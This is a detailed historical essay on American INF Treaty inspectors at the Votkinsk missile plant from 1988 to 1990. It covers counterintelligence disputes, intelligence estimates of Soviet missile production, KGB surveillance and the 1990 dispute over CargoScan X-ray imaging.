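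Under the plan, everyone assigned to Votkinsk would be subject to random polygraph tests, and the portal directorate would gain three posts for counterintelligence officers. These officers would rotate through the site, so there might be only one there at a time. Ritter recalls that the secretary of defense approved the plan and that Curran praised it as an outstanding piece of staff work.

Englund and Connell had been travelling and had not taken part. Englund returned the week the approval arrived and was furious. Lajoie called Ritter to a meeting with Curran and Englund, where Ritter did not speak. Curran defended the plan as sound and necessary, but Englund called it lunacy and said it was counterproductive.

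Lajoie's compromise gave Englund most of what he wanted. The secretary had ordered polygraphs, so there would be a programme, but Lajoie would take one test himself and then quietly close it. The three posts would stay, and Lajoie told Englund to be grateful for the extra people. Englund agreed, provided he could choose the officers and they worked directly for him. He then told Ritter that the only way to control him was "to own you".

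Soon afterwards Englund sent Ritter to Votkinsk as the advance party's counterintelligence officer. Kelley again objected to Ritter's Russian, so Ritter took a ten-day refresher course with Stuart O'Neill of the Air Force, another member of the counterintelligence staff, but neither improved much. Their weak Russian would have made it harder for them to notice a subtle approach to a colleague, and would also have made them odd choices for a secret mission to draw information out of Soviet engineers.

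### Protecting isolated residents

Curran and Ritter could argue first that residents would spend long enough in Votkinsk for a recruiter to find out what they wanted or feared. A resident would see the same escorts week after week, far from his family and the American embassy. Hughes was also about to hire most of the team in a few weeks, and those employees might never have lived under KGB surveillance.

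Counterintelligence protected the inspection as well as the inspectors, because a recruited resident could have told the Soviet Union how to try to get a banned missile past the gate. Residents knew how the Americans measured railcars, which equipment was unreliable and what made a duty officer suspicious.

Lifflander's later experience shows that the concern was reasonable. He had dreamed of joining the CIA and worked as a mechanic at the embassy in Moscow before he came to Votkinsk. The KGB suspected him of being an American agent and followed him, according to Connecticut Public's *A Conversation About Russia, the Cold War, and Espionage* (2015). At Votkinsk he broke the rules by becoming involved with one of the escorts. She was supposed to watch him for the KGB, and he later married her, according to a Moscow Times review of his memoir.

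Nothing in these accounts indicates that Lifflander gave away secrets, and they describe the KGB as mainly trying to find out whether he was a spy. But a recruiter could exploit a hidden relationship with someone who reports to a security service, and a resident in that position has a strong motive to keep quiet. The chance of a random test might have discouraged him from starting the relationship or prompted him to report it early. A counterintelligence officer at the site would at least have given him someone to tell about it.

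### Keeping the host's trust

Ritter reports Englund's verdict on the plan but not his reasons, though the work Englund faced suggests some. The portal teams were about to leave without agreed procedures for much of their work. Unlike nearly all the other inspectors, they did not rehearse at American missile sites that spring. Englund would have to settle the details with officials at a secret missile plant, and he needed them to believe that each American request served the treaty.

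A counterintelligence unit in the team would have made that harder if the Soviet side had learned of it. Soviet security officers could not have checked that its members were there only to protect their colleagues. They could have expelled the unit's members, restricted everyone's movements or argued that the whole post was a cover for espionage. The two sides also treated each other's inspectors reciprocally, and Ritter's duties at OSIA included coordinating this with the FBI office in Salt Lake City. Trouble in the Urals could therefore soon have affected the Soviet team in Utah, and vice versa.

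Random polygraphs about foreign contacts might have produced awkward answers from people who had done nothing wrong, because the residents' job required regular contact with Soviet citizens and many of the officers had years of such contact behind them. If the KGB had recruited none of them, any suspicion the tests raised would have been unfounded. Some residents might have protected themselves by avoiding the Soviet colleagues on whom the inspections depended.

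Englund knew the KGB threat well. During a fire at the American embassy in Moscow in 1977, he helped to secure classified papers from KGB officers disguised as firefighters, according to the Truthdig tribute. He won a medal for it. His objection is better read as a judgement about priorities than as naivety about the KGB.

Later evidence gives his approach some support. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, published in The Moscow Times, Lifflander wrote that two years of joint work had gone smoothly before the X-ray dispute of March 1990, and that Washington had given the team at Votkinsk full authority to make decisions. This is evidence of good working relations, but not that polygraphs would have ruined them, since OSIA never tried the programme on the residents.

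Concern for the host's trust does not fully explain the compromise. OSIA could have tested people in the United States, out of Soviet sight, but the counterintelligence officers had to live at the Soviet plant. If Englund had cared only about how the Americans looked to their hosts, the officers should have worried him more than the tests, yet the tests ended and the officers stayed. He most likely objected to both the effect on his own staff and the loss of control. Once the officers answered to him, he could stop them from doing anything that would alarm their hosts.

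Under that arrangement, an officer who worked for the site commander, and owed him the job, might hesitate to report that friendly relations had gone too far. Officers who reported to Curran could have given him a more independent warning. But officers outside the commander's authority might have damaged a delicate negotiation they did not understand. For a team of 30 people living at the host's gate, Englund had the better argument about who should direct daily work. The case against letting the officers also report separately to Curran is much weaker.

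### How much of Ritter's account other records confirm

Ritter is the only known source for the meeting in Lajoie's office. He published his account 29 years later, within weeks of Englund's death, in an article that praises Englund throughout and gives Curran's side in one sentence. He has also presented the Votkinsk inspections as a model for better relations with Russia, which gives him a further reason to favour Englund, who put cooperation first.

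Other records confirm much of the setting, as the following comparison shows.

| Ritter's account | Independent record |
|---|---|
| Curran ran counterintelligence at OSIA | Harahan lists him in that post from March 1988 |
| Englund and Connell were often away that spring | The chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists has Connell in Geneva and Vienna and Englund in Salt Lake City |
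| Ritter and O'Neill went to work for Englund | The same chapter names both on Englund and Connell's staff that spring, but has them tracking equipment and does not mention counterintelligence |
| The secretary of defense approved polygraphs and three posts | No independent confirmation |
| Lajoie took one test and closed the programme | No independent confirmation |

The dispute is also consistent with the dates. Curran arrived in March, Ritter says the plan took weeks, and the advance party was in Votkinsk by 21 June, so the meeting probably took place between April and early June 1988.

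Ritter gets some details wrong. The Truthdig article puts the first inspections in 1987 instead of 1988, and his figures for the first team at Votkinsk add up to 19, against about 25 in the official history. He remembers working at OSIA's offices by the middle of January, but Harahan dates the arrival of the first staff to 8 February. He calls O'Neill a captain, while the official history gives his rank as first lieutenant. Such slips are common in memoirs and none of them casts doubt on the dispute itself, but they are a reason to treat his quotations of what people said in 1988 as approximate.

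His account is somewhat more credible because it does not flatter him. He appears as a junior officer who knew little about the subject, won approval for a plan while the responsible colonels were away, and then sat silent while they argued about it. Someone inventing the episode to honour Englund would have had little need to embarrass himself this much.

Ritter also kept a large archive of inspectors' logs, reports and letters, which he used for a book on Votkinsk. This makes him a better witness than most to events at the site. The archive may not help with the polygraph dispute, which took place in Washington before the first inspectors left. A Pentagon file on the plan would be more useful, but if Lajoie closed the programme as quietly as Ritter says, the file might record its approval without showing that it ended after one test.

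The counterintelligence posts therefore probably existed, and people probably argued over them. Ritter is the only source for the random polygraphs, the secretary's approval and the terms of Lajoie's compromise.

### Whether inspectors had orders to collect intelligence

Nothing in the public sources examined here shows that an intelligence agency ordered an inspector at Votkinsk to collect information beyond what the treaty required. Convincing evidence would be a list of questions from an agency, instructions to debrief returning inspectors on matters outside the treaty, or an inspector's statement that he had received such orders.

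Some facts that could look like evidence of orders to spy have ordinary explanations. The Defense Intelligence College organised the inspectors' training, but Harahan writes that treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior policy officials taught the initial course. Before the first trip by Ritter, an intelligence officer, Englund told him to keep "your eyes open, your mouth shut and your brain on". In Ritter's telling, this was advice to a beginner who had to learn portal monitoring quickly, although he also used the trip to learn what he could about the plant and the town.

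The counterintelligence officers also did ordinary inspection work. Ritter led the first patrol around the plant's perimeter. O'Neill, whose name Ritter later spelled O'Neal, was the first American inspector to examine an SS-25 in its canister from the outside and the first to look inside an opened canister. He also carried out the first X-ray inspection of an SS-25. These were the most revealing inspections the treaty allowed, but any inspector could have done them under the rules, so they do not show that he had a second mission.

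Ritter does not allege intelligence collection at Votkinsk, which is some evidence against it. He has accused the CIA at length of trying to turn later weapons inspections in Iraq into an intelligence operation, so he is plainly willing to make such a charge. In a 1998 interview for the Yale Oral History program, he said he had an extensive background in intelligence operations, collection and analysis, "and also arms control". He then mentioned OSIA, which suggests he counted his time there as arms control. But he admires the men who ran Votkinsk, and as a lieutenant he might not have known about orders to someone else.

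The official documents also have gaps. Ritter describes his archive as unclassified, so it would not contain any secret reports inspectors may have written. The Defense Department and other agencies reviewed Harahan's history in a process he called "longer and more recondite than anticipated". Reviewers could have removed a passage about intelligence collection, or there may never have been one.

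## What American inspectors could learn at Votkinsk

Even inspectors with no secret orders would have learned things at Votkinsk that American intelligence agencies wanted to know. Their compound stood 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit, which they watched day and night. As Ritter wrote in Truthdig, human inspectors could "see (and comprehend) things that remote sensing could not", which was one reason both governments had resisted using them since the 1950s.

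Official documents record some of what the Americans learned, and other details are known only from inspectors' memories. The rest is inferred from where the inspectors stood and what passed in front of them.

### The argument over the SS-20 force

The most contested question in early 1988 was how many SS-20s the Soviet Union had. Its declaration of 650 embarrassed the agencies with the lowest estimates. The year before, the CIA and the State Department had both estimated 550 to 600, according to a New York City Tribune report in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). They then raised their estimates to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept its own at 1,000 to 1,200. The Pentagon estimated that there were 800 to 900 missiles in the field, assuming at least one spare for every launcher, and another 200 to 300 in storage. A draft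 of the agencies' joint estimate for 1988 gave 950.

The Tribune also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked the DIA's director to lower his number because a high one might endanger ratification. He refused on the grounds that no new intelligence cast doubt on the number. The Tribune's sources for this part of the story were unnamed officials.

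Meanwhile, Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading critic, was accusing the Soviet Union of hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s. He had attacked the CIA's estimates for years. To prepare the CIA director for a Senate hearing that February, staff gave him a 1985 letter in which Helms had asked whether the agency's work showed a "pro-Soviet bias".

The newspaper's figures are fairly consistent with the agencies' own. The CIA's secret memorandum *Soviet Military Production, 1975-88* (September 1989) lists the agencies' estimates side by side. The agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had built, whereas the newspaper had reported how many it still had.

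| Estimated missiles built | DIA | CIA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20s, 1975–82 | 735 | 652 | 545 |
| SS-20s, 1983–85 | 355 | 97 | 171 |
| SS-20s, 1986–88 | 135 | 42 | 83 |
| SS-20s, total | 1,225 | 791 | 799 |
| SS-25s, 1988 only | 90 | 80 | 70 |

The CIA and the State Department again had similar estimates of the SS-20 total, and the DIA's was far higher. The Soviet Union had used up some SS-20s in flight tests, so each estimate should exceed the 650 it declared. Testing might plausibly explain the CIA's excess of 141, but hardly the DIA's excess of 575.

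More than half of the difference between the CIA and DIA estimates comes from the years 1983 to 1985. The DIA believed that the Soviet Union kept building more than 100 SS-20s a year, while the CIA believed that output fell to 41 in 1983, 49 in 1984 and 7 in 1985. The DIA took the tests and deployments that the United States had observed, added the reloads it thought Soviet forces required, and inferred how many missiles the factory must have built.

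Observing the bases left much room for such assumptions. The CIA's *The SS-20* lists 198 missiles deployed at the end of 1980, not counting reloads. By the three agencies' 1989 estimates, the Soviet Union had built between 385 and 495 missiles by the end of 1980. The deployed missiles were therefore at most about half of the total, and analysts had to estimate the rest.

The inspectors could not settle this argument by watching the gate. The SS-20s in dispute had left the plant before July 1988, so a count that began then could show only whether more were leaving. Long-serving managers presumably knew the real total. An inspector who tried to draw it out of them would have been collecting intelligence deliberately, and neither Ritter nor Lifflander describes such an attempt in his articles about Votkinsk.

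### Counting SS-25s

Analysts could learn much more about the permitted missile, the SS-25. Since the plant had stopped assembling SS-20s, the number of large missiles in each monthly report was in effect a count of SS-25 deliveries. The official history documents the reports. American analysts could easily have used them to calculate SS-25 production, but it is an inference that they did.

Suppose that the inspectors counted six such missiles a month, or 72 a year. The three agencies' estimates for 1988 were 70, 80 and 90, so a total of 72 would support the State Department's figure and count heavily against the DIA's. Analysts would not need to wait a full year. After six months the inspectors would have counted 36 missiles, compared with the 35, 40 and 45 implied by the estimates.

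Analysts who relied on satellites had a harder task because they could not see missiles under a factory roof. They had to start from what appeared at bases and test ranges and add an allowance for missiles in storage or in transit. The CIA memorandum therefore gave its estimates in bands of confidence. One band ran from 10 to 25 per cent either side of the figure. At 25 per cent, an estimate of 80 missiles would cover anything from 60 to 100. A count at the gate had no such margin and was available within days of the end of the month.

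However, the count was exact only for departures. Finished missiles could wait inside the plant, and a missile that had come back for repair would leave a second time. A canister might also hold an inert training missile, which inspectors could not have told from a live one by measuring the outside. Over a year, the differences between departures and production would probably have been small.

The 1989 memorandum gives some indication of whether the agencies relied on the count. They used information up to 1 August 1989, when the inspectors had been at the gate for 13 months, but still differed by 20 missiles over SS-25 production in 1988. Inspections began only in July of that year, so the agencies could have accepted the count and disagreed about the earlier months. But all three gave round numbers, which look more like estimates than totals that include half a year of exact counts, and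 none of the released footnotes connects the SS-25 figures with inspections. The agencies may have left the gate count out of this document, or the CIA may have withheld a passage about it.

### Serial numbers from other inspections

The agencies did use other INF inspections to estimate production. In footnotes to the same memorandum, they reported obtaining a large sample of factory markings from the SS-12 and SS-23, two shorter-range missiles that the treaty banned, and expected to make "major revisions" to their production estimates as a result. Visiting teams must have collected these markings elsewhere, because the Votkinsk team's job was to watch what left one plant.

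The released text does not explain how the analysts used the markings, but there is a standard way to estimate production from serial numbers. Suppose a factory numbers its missiles from 1 upwards without gaps, and inspectors see a random sample of *k* missiles, the highest numbered *m*. A good estimate of the total built is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. If inspectors saw 20 missiles and the highest number was 190, the estimate would be 190 + 9.5 − 1, or about 199. The method fails if the factory skips numbers or uses a code, so analysts would first have to work out the numbering system.

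The agencies also analysed serial numbers from the SSC-X-4, a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and found signs that the Soviet Union had built more of them than it had declared or used up in flight tests. They judged that it had most likely converted the unaccounted-for missiles into SS-N-21s, a sea-launched type that the INF Treaty did not cover.

This is a documented use of inspection data to learn about Soviet production. It also had a legitimate purpose under the treaty, since undeclared ground-launched missiles would have been a violation. An analyst could use the same list of numbers to check the Soviet declaration and to reconstruct a factory's output, so a host country could hardly have allowed the first use and prevented the second.

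At Votkinsk, an inspector measuring an SS-25 canister inside its railcar could have read any number painted on it. The public accounts do not record whether the canisters had such numbers or whether anyone wrote them down.

One hint that the CIA valued work done at Votkinsk itself comes from a press profile of Ritter, which the blog Progress Pond reposted. According to the profile, Marine Corps records showed that he had received a classified commendation from the CIA for his work there. An officer who receives such a commendation reads the letter and then returns it to the agency.

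The evidence is second-hand, and the reason for the commendation is secret. The CIA might have been thanking Ritter for his counterintelligence work, help in judging Soviet compliance, or information about the plant. The letter would show that the agency followed and approved of his work at Votkinsk, but not that it had given him orders.

### Railcars and the plant's working day

The monthly reports document canister measurements, which an analyst could use to set an upper limit on the size of the missile inside.

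Lifflander also recalled in The Moscow Times that an SS-25 left the plant in a grey railcar with six axles, accompanied by two soldiers with Kalashnikov rifles. He said inspectors had to shimmy along the canister inside the railcar to measure it. Knowing exactly what the railcar looked like may have helped satellite analysts, who could have searched for the same type in rail yards and at missile bases, though it is an inference that they did so.

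From the first day, the inspectors monitored every road vehicle and railcar leaving the plant, with a duty officer and three inspectors on each shift. By June 1989 they were also using their television cameras and infrared sensors, according to the first-year chapter on FAS's site.

After months of watching the factory gate, the Americans could probably tell when the plant changed shifts, whether it worked at night, which days missiles tended to leave and when traffic fell off. Supplies presumably came in by the same road and railway. The inspectors had no right to examine incoming wagons, but they could hardly avoid seeing them. A rise in deliveries might have suggested that the plant was about to build more missiles, weeks before any left.

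All of this is inference, although the logs and reports in Ritter's archive, some of them hour by hour, may record part of it.

The perimeter patrols probably yielded less. The 4.7-kilometre route stayed outside the wall. A patrol might have noticed noise, smells or lit windows at night, but satellites already provided a better view of the buildings.

### Managers, hospitals and the local newspaper

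American officers came to know the plant's managers well. In the first weeks Englund and his deputy met often with Tomilov and Lopatin to discuss treaty rights, building schedules and the technical details of the American equipment, according to the chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans must also have formed a view of who could decide alone, who had to ask Moscow and how long an answer took, all of which is useful to anyone studying a foreign defence industry.

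The building work brought the inspectors into contact with more people. Over the first winter, the Americans and Soviet engineers spent thousands of hours digging cable channels, pouring concrete and installing equipment. Ritter remembers that Anatoli Chernenko, who was responsible for construction, had to overcome Soviet bureaucracy and "American incompetence" to finish it. He also names several factory workers who took part after careers spent mainly building missiles.

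By 1990 the Americans were hearing about the plant's money troubles. During the dispute over X-rays that March, Soviet staff told them that the Defence Ministry's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help to pay. Lifflander also recalls that a respected former director had killed himself the week before. He attributes the death to Parkinson's disease and to the director's inability to adjust to perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of restructuring. Both accounts come from Lifflander's memory 25 years later. An analyst who heard them at the time would have learned that the ministry now fined one of its most important missile plants for delays, and that the managers were under strain.

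The inspectors read the town's Communist Party newspaper, *Leninski Put'* ("Lenin's Path"), for local news. Ritter arrived in June 1988, as Gorbachev was using a party conference to spread his reforms. He recalls that under the new openness the paper changed from a mouthpiece into an outlet for serious investigative reporting. He kept its articles alongside his inspection reports. Foreigners elsewhere would probably have struggled to get a local paper from a closed town.

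Ritter used both kinds of material in an article on the plant's conversion to civilian work, published in the journal *Problems of Communism* in autumn 1991. The Defense Department reviewed the manuscript and objected to the parts that drew on inspection reports, because publishing them might break the treaty's rule on disclosure. He reached an agreement with the department over the article but gave up a planned book. He felt free to use the reports only after the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

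This episode is good evidence that routine, unclassified portal reports contained information about the plant's economic life. Ritter found enough in them to support a published study of the defence factory. Intelligence analysts could have read the same reports years earlier, without asking an inspector to do anything unusual.

In the CIA memorandum, the agencies wrote that the Soviet leadership had clearly decided during 1988 to move some resources from military to civilian production, but they could not yet tell how far this had gone. Almost everyone in Votkinsk depended on one plant for a living, so a change in its orders would soon have affected the shops, the housing queue and the letters page. No released document connects the inspectors' reports from the town with the agencies' assessment, but the reports would have been relevant to it.

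Medical care gave the Americans another view of Soviet life. Phyllis Sanders, the Hughes nurse, had to know where she could send a sick colleague, so she investigated the local medical system and wrote down her opinions of it. She described this work in the 1992 letter that FAS reproduces. Doctors at a heart clinic in Izhevsk, the nearest large city, helped save an inspector who had a heart attack, and Ritter credits the clinic with shaping the Americans' relations with Soviet citizens in general. Sanders had a sound medical reason for every question she asked, but her notes could also have interested an analyst who wanted to know how well a defence region looked after its people.

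### Living on 2.5 acres

Sanders described the Soviet limits on daily life in the same letter. The compound housed 30 people on about 2.5 acres (one hectare). They had to ask 24 hours ahead for permission to leave, and the Soviets refused about as often as they agreed. An escort stayed with the inspectors throughout each outing, and they had to keep to the place or activity they had named.

Ritter remembers more freedom, writing of "extensive contact" with the people of Votkinsk and saying that "we lived among them". His account and Sanders's may both be accurate, because they describe different periods. In the summer of 1988 the team stayed in a hotel in the town, and Soviet escorts took each shift 15 kilometres to the plant by bus. The permanent compound at the gate, which had three dormitories, opened in June 1989. Sanders came in 1991 and wrote her letter near the end of 1992, when the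 restrictions were still in place even though the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The new housing was more comfortable, but it ended the Americans' daily trip through the town. This suited Soviet officials, because the inspectors now slept where they worked and needed permission to go anywhere else. Nobody has produced a document showing that the officials wanted this.

The 24-hour rule gave the hosts time to check the destination, choose an escort and warn the people there. An inspector could not visit a shop on impulse on the day a delivery failed to arrive. Frequent refusals would also have made it hard to guess the reason for any one of them. If the hosts had refused only when something secret was happening, the Americans could have learned to treat a refusal as a sign of secret activity.

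Soviet builders had put up the dormitories and offices, so a cautious resident would have assumed they contained microphones, even though the treaty protected the buildings from searches. The Americans furnished them with goods from home, which may have removed one other place to hide a device. There is no public report of anyone finding such a device.

These controls limited where the Americans went more than whom they met. An escort who stops an inspector from wandering off also talks to him all day. Official hospitality provided some of the best opportunities for conversation. Sanders remembered dinners with American generals and Soviet officials at a dacha in the forest. Soviet officials brought their families to a picnic that the Americans gave on 4 July 1989, according to a photograph caption in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history.

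Both governments evidently thought such occasions helped the inspections run smoothly. The occasions also let any intelligence officers present, on either side, study people they would otherwise have known only by name.

### The KGB at the plant

Soviet missile plants were under close security supervision before any Americans arrived. Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, explains that state security agencies issued the clearances required for secret work and that political loyalty was the main test. Being refused clearance could damage a career. She also describes the secret police's "double presence" in industrial enterprises. She writes about Soviet industry in general, so her work indicates what was normal but is not evidence about Votkinsk.

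Russian accounts of what the KGB did inside the plant are hard to find. The KGB probably told workers what they could say to the Americans, and managers probably kept sensitive items indoors or moved them when the inspectors could not see. These are inferences, though both would have been ordinary precautions.

Most of what is known comes from the American side. According to *A Tale of Love and Friendship*, a 2014 Moscow Times review of Lifflander's memoir, the local KGB directorate assumed that all 30 Americans were spies. This assumption avoided the risk of overlooking an intelligence officer among the technicians. But the team included cooks, medical staff and civil engineers, and following them left less time to watch people with a background in intelligence.

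The assumption that everyone was a spy also made innocent behaviour look suspicious. Sanders's questions about hospitals, Ritter's collection of newspapers and Lifflander's interest in an escort would all have fitted it, so a KGB officer who held it could not easily discover that someone was not a spy.

### Interpreters and marriages

Soviet officials created much of the opportunity for romance. According to Lifflander, the Defence Ministry, in its rush to prepare for the Americans, hired a group of young women who had just graduated in languages, while the United States sent mostly men. At least half a dozen marriages followed.

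Lifflander had earlier driven the school bus at the embassy in Moscow, where both the Soviet authorities and the embassy's own rules forbade meaningful contact with Soviet citizens, according to the review in The Moscow Times. His job at Votkinsk required such contact. Inspectors needed interpreters at every measurement, and the same few people worked together for months. A ban on friendship would have been hard to enforce and might have made the inspections slower and more hostile.

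An interpreter who was close to an American might help the KGB by finding out whether he worked for an intelligence agency, but the relationship was also a risk. She had attended meetings, learned which American requests worried the managers and heard what escorts should avoid mentioning. If her loyalty shifted, her reports on the Americans became unreliable and she might give them information. If she married and left the country, the KGB could no longer control whom she told.

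Lifflander's experience suggests that local KGB officers saw his relationship with Alla, the escort he later married, mainly as a danger. Their suspicion of him nearly separated the couple permanently. If the KGB had hoped to recruit him through the relationship, it would have had more reason to encourage it, although it might also have pressured the couple to make him cooperate. His account is not enough to establish the KGB's motive, because he saw its actions but not its files.

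A resident who married openly could no longer be blackmailed over a hidden affair, but the marriage gave the American government a related problem. The KGB could put pressure on the couple through any parents or brothers the new spouse had in the Soviet Union. American security officials also had to ask whether the spouse had ever reported to the KGB, and even an honest denial could not settle the question.

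Ritter's later career shows how such a marriage could limit an inspector's prospects in intelligence work. Government sources quoted in the profile on Progress Pond said that the CIA tried to hire him in 1991 and 1996, largely because of his work at Votkinsk, but turned him down both times after questions arose about his marriage to a former Soviet interpreter. The CIA thus valued what he had learned from close contact with Soviet citizens but was unwilling to accept the personal ties that contact could bring. Other residents who married interpreters and wanted to stay in secret work may have had the same difficulty.

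None of these accounts describes the KGB trying to recruit an American at Votkinsk, or an American trying to recruit a Soviet employee. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried, because an American inspector who reported an approach would have told a counterintelligence officer, whose files are still secret, and one who accepted would have had good reason to keep quiet.

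## The 1990 dispute over X-raying missiles at Votkinsk

For their first 20 months at Votkinsk, the Americans could not see inside most of the missile canisters that left the plant. The treaty let them have eight canisters a year opened and image the others, but they did not finish installing CargoScan, their X-ray system, until January 1990. When they tried to use it on 1 March, the Soviets refused to let them, and the dispute reached the two countries' foreign ministers.

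### What eight viewings a year could catch

Suppose the plant shipped 72 large missiles a year, an invented figure, and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random. If one of the 72 held a disguised SS-20, their chance of opening it would be 8/72, or one in nine.

Their chances improve as the number of disguised missiles rises. With ten, the probability that all eight viewings miss them is

62/72 × 61/71 × 60/70 × … × 55/65 ≈ 0.28

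so the inspectors have about a 72 per cent chance of opening at least one. With six disguised missiles the chance is about 52 per cent. Eight viewings would therefore probably have exposed a steady run of SS-20s, but they were a poor check on an occasional one. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a single SS-20, the inspectors would have had to open 65 of the 72 canisters.

How much this gap mattered is debatable. If Nitze was right that a secret stock of SS-20s would have little military value, a few extra missiles were a tolerable risk. But the US government always regarded CargoScan as critical to monitoring at Votkinsk, according to the part of Harahan's history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The government also faced political pressure. Lifflander recalled in The Moscow Times that Senator Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the machine's late arrival as proof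 that the treaty was unverifiable.

X-raying every canister would close the gap if the machine worked. But X-rays that can pass through a canister can also pass through a missile's casing, so the Americans might see the inside of a modern missile that the Soviet Union was entitled to build.

### How CargoScan worked

The 1989 memorandum of agreement on FAS's site lists the X-ray machine's specifications. An accelerator made by Varian Associates produced short pulses of X-rays with energies of up to nine million electronvolts, far higher than in a hospital X-ray. The beam had to pass through a railcar, a canister and part of a rocket motor. It was a vertical fan about a centimetre thick where it met the railcar.

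A cable pulled the railcar through the fan-shaped X-ray beam at 15 or 18 centimetres a second, depending on the frequency of the electricity supply. Detectors measured how much of the beam came through, and a computer assembled the slices into an image. At those speeds, the longest image the rules allowed would have taken about 20 seconds.

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk could show whatever a railcar held, so only limits on where the beam fell and what happened to the picture could protect the SS-25. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a scanner used to inspect freight at the Port of Tacoma, in Washington State, as the machine's direct descendant.

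The memorandum does not explain why it limited images to the top and bottom edges of the second stage. In a solid-fuel motor, a hollow channel usually runs down the middle of the propellant, and its shape affects how the thrust changes as the fuel burns. The limit was most likely meant to protect the design of this channel, since it ruled out images of the middle of the motor, where the channel would be.

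Soviet staff could make sure the scans stayed within these limits without relying on American software. They supplied the figures for the height of the detector array and confirmed the setting before each scan. They also put markers on the railcar that showed the operators when to turn the beam on and off. Soviet technicians could measure the beam's power with their own instruments.

The two sides checked the radiation detectors on the railcar together, so neither had to rely on the other's word. Both controlled the container that held the detectors. Before a scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that every detector read zero, then tested two, picked at random, with a known dose. After the scan, both sides read the detectors.

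The finished image appeared on a video screen. The inspectors then stored it permanently at the portal and made two paper copies, which an inspector and an escort both signed for the monthly report. The Soviet side received a copy of every picture, but the memorandum did not specify how the Americans would store the permanent version or how the Soviet side could be sure that nobody copied it and took the copy away.

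### From the February objections to the first scans

Soviet engineers had laid a foundation and a rail spur at the site and built a shielding wall during the treaty's first year. By mid-November 1989 all of CargoScan's modules were in place except the accelerator, and Soviet officials indicated that installing it could go ahead. American experts installed and tested the accelerator in January and declared the system ready.

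In late February, according to Harahan's chapter on FAS's site, Soviet officials raised several objections about storage on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection, citing the treaty and the memorandum as his authority to use the machine, but the Soviet officials were not persuaded.

On Thursday 1 March the plant declared a railcar containing a missile. The inspectors climbed in to measure the canister, and Lifflander remembers the lights failing briefly as they worked. Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviet side had not accepted that CargoScan was ready for use and would not move the railcar to it. According to Lifflander, the White House asked the Kremlin for a pause. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in the inspection building inside the American compound, where the inspectors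 could watch it.

The missile stayed there for eight days. The columnists Evans and Novak wrote in The Washington Post that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander, who was there, called this hysterical. He recalled that the guards never pointed their rifles at anyone and put them on the floor while the Americans threw a football around.

On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they were moving the railcar out immediately and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its right to image the missile. He asked for photographs and used one of the eight yearly viewings to have the canister opened. The Soviet staff opened it, the inspectors saw the three stages of an SS-25, and the railcar left.

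Two more railcars with missiles left later the same day, over American objections. The inspectors measured them by hand, but Harahan does not mention anyone opening their canisters. The Americans therefore had only the outside measurements and the Soviet declarations to rely on for those two missiles.

Secretary of State James Baker protested officially to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to another page of the history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the two governments normally referred disputes from the portals to the Special Verification Commission, the joint body in Geneva that dealt with the treaty's implementation. This time they sent experts to the plant. George Look, who represented the US defense secretary on the commission, led the American group, and Lev Kokurin, the defense industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviet group.

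They spent five days going through the equipment and procedures with Peterson, Colonel Connell and Tomilov, the plant official in charge of treaty matters. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. Harahan does not list the changes. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles as they left the plant.

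The participants disagree about how serious the breach was. Ritter wrote in Truthdig that the inspectors declared the Soviet actions to be treaty violations, while Lifflander wrote that the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation. Both could be right if the inspectors protested strongly at the gate and Washington later chose a milder label. Ritter also wrote that the Soviet side accused the Americans of illegally intruding on the plant's operations and at one point presented a bill for the delay.

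### Secrecy, safety and unfinished procedures

Lifflander recalled that the Soviet side worried that the X-rays might reveal design details. Its officials had agreed in December to let the Americans image the edges of the second stage, so by February they had less reason to object to the image itself than to what the Americans might do with it later. This would explain the complaint about magnetic tape. Unlike a paper print, which fixes one version of an image, a tape could hold the underlying measurements, and an analyst in the United States could reprocess them to bring out more detail.

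Tape also made it harder to confirm that the inspectors had erased an image that extended beyond the permitted area. Soviet staff could watch them clear the machine's memory, but if the system was also writing to tape, they could not have been sure that no other copy existed.

Opening the canister on 9 March revealed the outside of the whole missile, but flashlights could not show the inside of a motor. That may be why officials anxious about secrets preferred it to a scan. The viewing is also some evidence against a more suspicious explanation, that the Soviet side refused the scan because it was shipping SS-20s, but it doesn't settle the matter for the two later missiles.

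Lifflander also remembered Soviet concern about the effect of powerful X-rays on solid fuel. The memorandum's figures suggest that a normal scan delivered very little radiation. The accelerator could produce at most 780 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a minute at one metre. The railcar's wall was at least three metres away, and the beam's spread over that distance cut the rate to a ninth, or about 87 rads a minute. Each spot on the wall passed through the beam in less than a tenth of a second, so it received about 0.13 rads, roughly a tenth of the dose from an ordinary hospital CT scan.

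If the railcar had stuck with the beam on, however, one spot would have received more than that every second. A plant manager had good reason to ask who would switch off the beam, and how quickly, if this happened with a fully fuelled missile in the machine.

The procedures also had gaps. The memorandum gave the two sides three months after installation to finish testing two types of radiation detector for the railcar. The accelerator was installed in January, so that period ran into April. The two sides also had to agree on objective criteria for judging whether the machine was working properly when an image was too poor to use. The public accounts do not show whether they had completed either task by 1 March.

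The memorandum also did not state who decided when the machine was ready. Signing the inventory of a shipment allowed the inspecting party to begin using the equipment, which supported Peterson's position. But the inspectors also had to discuss the operating manuals with the host before using them, which supported the Soviet position if any manuals were missing.

The four-hour limit on repairs, which did not apply if the host had caused the fault, did not help resolve the two sides' disagreement over whether the machine was ready.

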